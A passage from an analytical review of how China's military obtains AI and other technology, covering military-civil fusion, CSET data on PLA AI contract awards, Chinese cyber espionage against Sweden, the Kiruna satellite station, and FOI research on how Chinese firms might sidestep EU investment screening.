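At least some of the obstacles from 2020 to 2022 appear to have persisted. The later authors still describe scarce and poorly integrated data, especially for underwater operations and air combat, and Wang and colleagues conclude that communication between systems is still a significant challenge. It is harder to tell whether the problems have shrunk, because the two reviews selected their articles differently. For example, Bresnick found widespread concern that AI could start or escalate wars, while Wang and colleagues found little. But Bresnick had searched for articles that combined AI with terms such as "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which made that concern more likely to appear. Wang and colleagues recommend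 following the PLA's progress on data by watching its exercises and the uncrewed systems it puts into service, since both would supply the real-world data that its researchers lack.

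## Military-civil fusion and the acquisition of foreign technology

If the PLA's own institutes can't supply the sensors, data or software it wants, it can turn to China's civilian economy, through military-civil fusion, or to other countries. Several FOI studies examine how China obtains technology abroad, including through espionage, company acquisitions and access to Swedish infrastructure. These studies mostly concern dual-use technology in general and seldom discuss AI separately.

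### How civilian technology reaches the PLA

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou 2025), traces Chinese leaders' efforts to connect the military and civilian sectors to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged defence companies to also make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a pillar of defence policy. Deng mainly wanted the defence industry to help the civilian economy, while Xi also wants civilian companies and universities to strengthen the armed forces. Beijing has used the term less often in public in recent years, but its goals for the defence sector have not changed.

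A civilian technology can take several routes to the PLA:

- **Shared research.** A university works with a defence company or develops something for the PLA under contract. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, has signed research agreements with the state aircraft and shipbuilding groups.
- **Procurement.** The PLA buys a product from a private company, sometimes after asking for changes.
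- **Shared infrastructure.** The armed forces use a civilian satellite, communications network or data centre.
- **Investment.** A government puts money into a company whose products have both civilian and military uses.

The drone maker Sichuan Tengden was established in 2016. Its founder had been deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute and had helped design the J-10 fighter. Two regional governments invested in the company, and it later sold the TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. According to McFaul and colleagues, the sale was one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete military system.

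Civilian AI software usually needs more work before soldiers can use it. For example, a company might have software that counts trucks on building sites from drone video, and the PLA might want to use it to find missile launchers. The company could reuse much of its code, but it would need pictures of launchers, including camouflaged ones, and would have to make the program run on a military drone with a poor radio link. Only the PLA can supply some of those pictures, so fusion also requires the military to share data with outsiders, which armies tend to dislike.

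A policy that encourages such transfers isn't proof that any particular company or university takes part. ISDP (2026) argues that fusion "fundamentally blurs the line between commercial and strategic activities" and that European firms may unknowingly help the PLA through partners they consider civilian. Firms therefore have good reason to check individual partners. UI (2025), the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, explains that Article 7 of China's 2017 intelligence law requires all organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with the intelligence service. A Chinese company would therefore find it hard to refuse a request, but the law isn't evidence that anyone has made one.

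Better evidence would be specific to the organization. A contract to build navigation software for a drone swarm is strong evidence that a university works for the military. A general cooperation agreement with a defence company is weaker evidence, because such agreements may lead to little. The absence of public evidence doesn't prove that a university has no military ties, since the PLA keeps some contracts secret.

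### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

Contract awards provide this kind of specific evidence. They come one stage after the requests for proposals that CSET examined in its study of the PLA's wish list. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published from January 2023 to December 2024. Of the 3,789 organizations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract. They looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more, and sorted them into state-owned companies, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership.

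| Type of supplier | Number with two or more contracts | Total disclosed value | Average disclosed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were still state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned maker of radars and command systems, won 90. Nontraditional vendors together won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but most were small. Only one of these vendors, iFlytek Digital, won as many as 20, including work on a system for processing and translating speech.

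Nontraditional vendors can still have ties to the state. The AI company iFlytek, which helped build the government's surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet, reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but iFlytek executives were among the ultimate owners afterwards. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of the vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. Their figures are better evidence that the PLA has found new suppliers than that it has opened itself to a free private market.

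The bidding data suggest some real competition. Nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts they bid for, nearly the same as the 63 per cent for state-owned companies. However, each notice names only the three most competitive bidders. If these vendors often finish fourth or fifth, the data omit those losses and overstate their success rate.

Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute had rated 29 as high or very high risk because of their links to the military, and 14 as medium or low risk. It hadn't listed the other eight. East China Normal University, which was rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software that helps uncrewed vehicles interpret their surroundings. Beijing University of Technology, which wasn't listed, won a contract for a prototype that helps a swarm navigate. A foreign university that relied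 on the ratings alone could have missed both. But a handful of contracts doesn't mean that every department at these universities works for the PLA.

It is less clear how much of this the fusion policy caused. Award notices rose from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, including 73 from 2015 to 2017, soon after Beijing began reforms to bring civilian companies into defence. But China's whole technology sector was booming in those years, so many of the companies might have appeared anyway. McFaul and colleagues don't claim to know which explanation is right.

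The sums are also small. The 2,090 notices that listed a price totaled $535.5 million over two years, while China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year. Secret contracts would raise the total, perhaps by a lot. A small public contract can still matter, because a supplier that performs well may get access to contracts the PLA doesn't advertise.

Before these figures existed, Kania (2023), in *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, testimony to a US congressional commission, thought fusion was unlikely to become the seamless system that the Party wants but still considered it a critical enabler. The contract data fit this view fairly well. They are also compatible with Sinkkonen's judgement that fusion has had limited success overall, because a policy can bring in useful software while doing little to open up the market for fighters and warships, where state-owned companies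 are still shielded from competition.

The awards also show that the PLA is drawing on at least some of the entrepreneurial companies that Edvardsson Lampinen counts among China's strengths, but not whether troops use the products well.

### Cyber espionage against Sweden

In March 2019 FOI published a memo by the analyst Johan Englund on Chinese industrial cyber espionage. According to Chinascope's *Swedish Defense Research Agency Suspects Beijing of Cyber Espionage Activities*, Englund described hacking as one of several methods China uses to reach its strategic goals, alongside legal ones such as buying companies, collaborating on research and hiring foreign experts. He considered Sweden particularly exposed because of its open, innovative economy and advanced manufacturing.

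Methods of acquiring foreign technology can partly replace each other. Suppose a Chinese manufacturer wants a Swedish company's process for making a radar component. It could try to buy the company, recruit one of its engineers, or fund a joint project at a university where the engineer's former colleagues work. If a government blocks the purchase, the other methods become more attractive. Hackers could steal the drawings, but drawings often leave out what experienced staff know about making the process work, so the manufacturer may still need to hire someone who has done it. Blocking only one method may therefore protect a country less than it expects.

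Englund used only open sources, which contain particularly little information about espionage. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about break-ins, and the agencies that trace hackers seldom publish all their evidence. According to Chinascope's summary, the FOI analysts believe the Chinese government spies on Sweden to gain an economic advantage. The memo was therefore about industry in general, not AI or the PLA. A stolen industrial design could still help the PLA if military-civil fusion later brought it from a civilian manufacturer to a military one, but an analyst would have to demonstrate that transfer separately.

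An example of such espionage became public three months later. Stubbs, Menn and Bing (2019), in *Inside the West’s failed fight against China’s ‘Cloud Hopper’ hackers*, a Reuters investigation, found that suspected Chinese spies had hacked the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson five times between 2014 and 2017. In one attack, they came in through a connection to Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which supplied Ericsson with IT services. Ericsson had fought off a wave of attacks a year earlier, but its own defences couldn't fully protect it from a weakness at a supplier.

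Later research strengthened the case that the Chinese state is behind much of this hacking. MERICS found that many Chinese hacking groups have direct ties to the PLA or the Ministry of State Security, and it reported solid evidence that the government supports them financially. It also cites a European database that attributes 240 cyberattacks between 2005 and 2023 to China, more than to any other country, with Russia second at 158. The database includes only attacks that were discovered and traced, and it counts minor intrusions and major thefts equally. Johansson Vig (2025) concluded in the overview *Kinesisk underrättelseverksamhet* ("Chinese intelligence activities") that Chinese intelligence work had grown in scope and complexity over recent decades.

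The Chinese-language site of Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet, covered the memo within four days, and Chinascope drew on that story. The Swedish security police had already named Chinese intelligence as one of the main threats to the country, so Englund's conclusion was consistent with the official Swedish view.

### The satellite station in Kiruna

FOI also warned in 2019 about the Chinese-built satellite station in Kiruna, which opened in 2016 and relays images of the Arctic. Elmer reported in *Swedish defence agency warns satellite station could be serving Chinese military* that FOI researchers had told the Swedish broadcaster SVT that China's military could ultimately control this nominally civilian cooperation. They thought China might use the station to supplement its military intelligence, or as a backup if an enemy disabled its military satellites during a war.

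The location matters because many satellites that photograph the Earth pass close to the poles on every orbit, while the planet turns beneath them. A station in the far north can therefore contact such a satellite much more often than one in Beijing and receive its images sooner. That could matter a great deal to an officer who wants to know where a ship is now, though it makes little difference to a scientist measuring sea ice over several years.

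John Rydqvist, one of the FOI researchers, based the concern on the blurred line between China's civilian and military sectors. His argument that China could use the station for military purposes is plausible, because the same image can serve a scientist and an officer without any change to the satellite or the antenna, but it isn't evidence that the PLA had done so. Showing that would require knowing who chose what the satellites photographed and who received the images, and much of that information would be in China.

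The warning didn't concern AI either, although recognition software needs many recent images and would be more useful with a station that delivers them quickly. Elmer placed the warning in a wider controversy over Chinese projects in Sweden. It was especially awkward for the Swedish state, which owns the Swedish Space Corporation, a company that was cooperating with the Chinese station.

### Chinese investment and the EU's rules

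By then, Chinese investment had also become a political issue in Sweden. Bohman and Nymalm cite figures showing that Sweden received €6.5 billion in Chinese direct investment from 2000 to 2018, equal to about 1.4 per cent of its GDP in 2018. Only six EU countries had a higher share. Much of the investment came in 2017 and 2018 through a few large acquisitions. FOI mapped Chinese investments in Sweden in a 2023 survey, and UI later used the data in a review of Swedish-Chinese relations.

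Acquisitions can transfer technology quickly because the buyer gets the patents, the equipment and often the staff. Green and Tordoir (2026), in *Europe’s door to Chinese tech investment is still ajar*, call the 2010s a "European garage sale of high-tech firms to China". Their examples include the chip companies Silex (Sweden) and Nexperia (the Netherlands). They think that Europe has since learned to block such takeovers and that Chinese factories in Europe now pose harder problems.

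FOI took up the next question, how Chinese companies might respond to stricter screening, in a December 2026 report for the Ministry of Defence. Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI maps how Chinese firms could sidestep EU investment screening* (2026) lists four strategies:

- **Circumvention** means arranging an investment so that it avoids the strictest rules. A company might build a new factory instead of buying a competitor, because this seems less aggressive and some EU countries don't require screening for it. The researchers believe circumvention is very common.
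- **Camouflage** means hiding who owns the investor, for instance through a company in the British Virgin Islands. They judge it the least likely strategy, because the risk of exposure usually isn't worth it.
- **Cultivation** is the natural heading for lobbying and building relationships, which could matter more in future. The aim could be to get the EU to loosen its rules.
- **Compromise** is named in the article but not explained. In the ordinary sense of the word, it would mean conceding something to win approval, such as accepting a smaller stake or leaving sensitive data under European control.

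The researchers call these "ideal types" because companies rarely use one in pure form. They worked from theory, not from data on past investments, so "very common" is an informed judgement, not a measured frequency. Tobias Junerfält, a co-author, says that far from all Chinese investments are made at the direct request of the state, though companies are under strong pressure to act in the Party's interest.

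The most useful warning in the report may be that a Chinese company can gain influence without owning anything, through a side agreement or because a European company depends on its software updates. For example, a Swedish port might run its cranes on Chinese software. The supplier owns no shares in the port, so there is no investment to screen. But if the cranes need regular updates to work properly, the supplier could delay one during a dispute, or insist on access to the port's data as a condition of service. The port might give in because replacing the software would take a year. AI products could create the same dependence if customers need the supplier to keep a model running, although the published account of the report doesn't mention AI.

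Investment figures give some support to the point about new factories. According to Rhodium Group's *Chinese Investment in Europe Rises to Seven-Year High*, new-build projects were the main form of Chinese direct investment in the EU and Britain in 2025, at a record €8.9 billion out of €16.8 billion. But companies also build factories to be near their customers or to avoid tariffs, so the figure doesn't show how many wanted to avoid screening. Acquisitions also grew by 89 per cent that year, compared with 51 per cent for new-build projects, which is hard to explain if screening had made buying companies unattractive.

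Building a new plant in Sweden doesn't guarantee easy approval either. The Chinese company Putailai planned one in the north of the country that would have been Europe's largest producer of anode material for lithium-ion batteries. Löfgren and Jonsson (2026), in *The Putailai investment case*, found that a long official review created so much uncertainty that the company pulled out. They also blame mixed messages from the Swedish authorities, some of which were trying to attract Chinese capital. Sweden may screen an unusually large number of investments. It carried out about 42 per cent of all investment reviews in the EU in 2025, according to Johansson (2026), in *Sverige sticker ut i EU* ("Sweden stands out in the EU"). A company that wants to avoid scrutiny could therefore choose another member state and still have access to the whole European market.

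The EU's new screening regulation addresses part of this problem. The law firm Vinge notes that it creates a common database to prevent circumvention and requires countries to explain how they took each other's opinions into account. This should make it harder for an investor to try the same plan in several countries. The regulation would do less about dependence on software, which may not involve any investment.

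The Swedish government has also given FOI a practical role. The Inspectorate of Strategic Products has reviewed foreign investments since December 2023, and Nordic Defence Sector reported that the budget bill for 2025 proposed 4 million kronor a year for FOI to help with this work. The stated reason was FOI's expertise in technology, security and risk assessment rather than any particular study. The arrangement could give FOI's researchers experience of actual cases, which their theoretical report lacked, though they may not be able to publish much of it.

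### AI and the limits of restriction

FOI deals with AI more directly in a report on outbound investment, meaning money that European companies put into businesses abroad. Such investment can give a Chinese company capital, contacts and advice. UI (2026) cites the FOI report when discussing which technologies investment rules should cover. Proposals treat the whole semiconductor field as sensitive, but only parts of AI. FOI concludes that overly broad rules may cover technology that anyone can already buy, while overly narrow ones may let cutting-edge technology leak.

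Investment screening rules are especially hard to write for AI. Rules covering every company that uses machine learning would require officials to review investments in shopping apps and translation services, while rules covering only companies that train the largest models would miss a small firm that makes a simple program for coordinating drones. This gap appears to matter because, according to the contract data, the PLA buys much of its AI in small contracts from little-known companies. The rules would also need frequent revision, because a technique that only a few laboratories master this year may be freely available next year.

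FOI and CSET have similar worries about broad restrictions. McFaul and colleagues warn that blanket limits on research with Chinese universities could disrupt productive partnerships and weaken American science. They want controls based on evidence about particular organizations, most of which are not under US sanctions. In an FOI press release, Schröder says that China's aggressive acquisition of technology drives partners away, with Western countries, for example, closing the door to takeovers of prominent technology companies and to visiting Chinese researchers.

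Academic ties provide some evidence for this. CEIAS's *Sweden* (2025), a study of Swedish universities, found that their links with China began to slow in the late 2010s as diplomatic tensions and public scrutiny grew. In the United States, the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong, and the University of California, Berkeley ended its partnership with Tsinghua, after a congressional committee criticized such ties in 2024. Both Chinese universities appear among the PLA's AI suppliers in the CSET data, Shanghai Jiao Tong with 15 contracts and Tsinghua with seven. The rebound in Chinese acquisitions in Europe in 2025 suggests that companies still find access easier than universities do, at least outside the most sensitive technologies.
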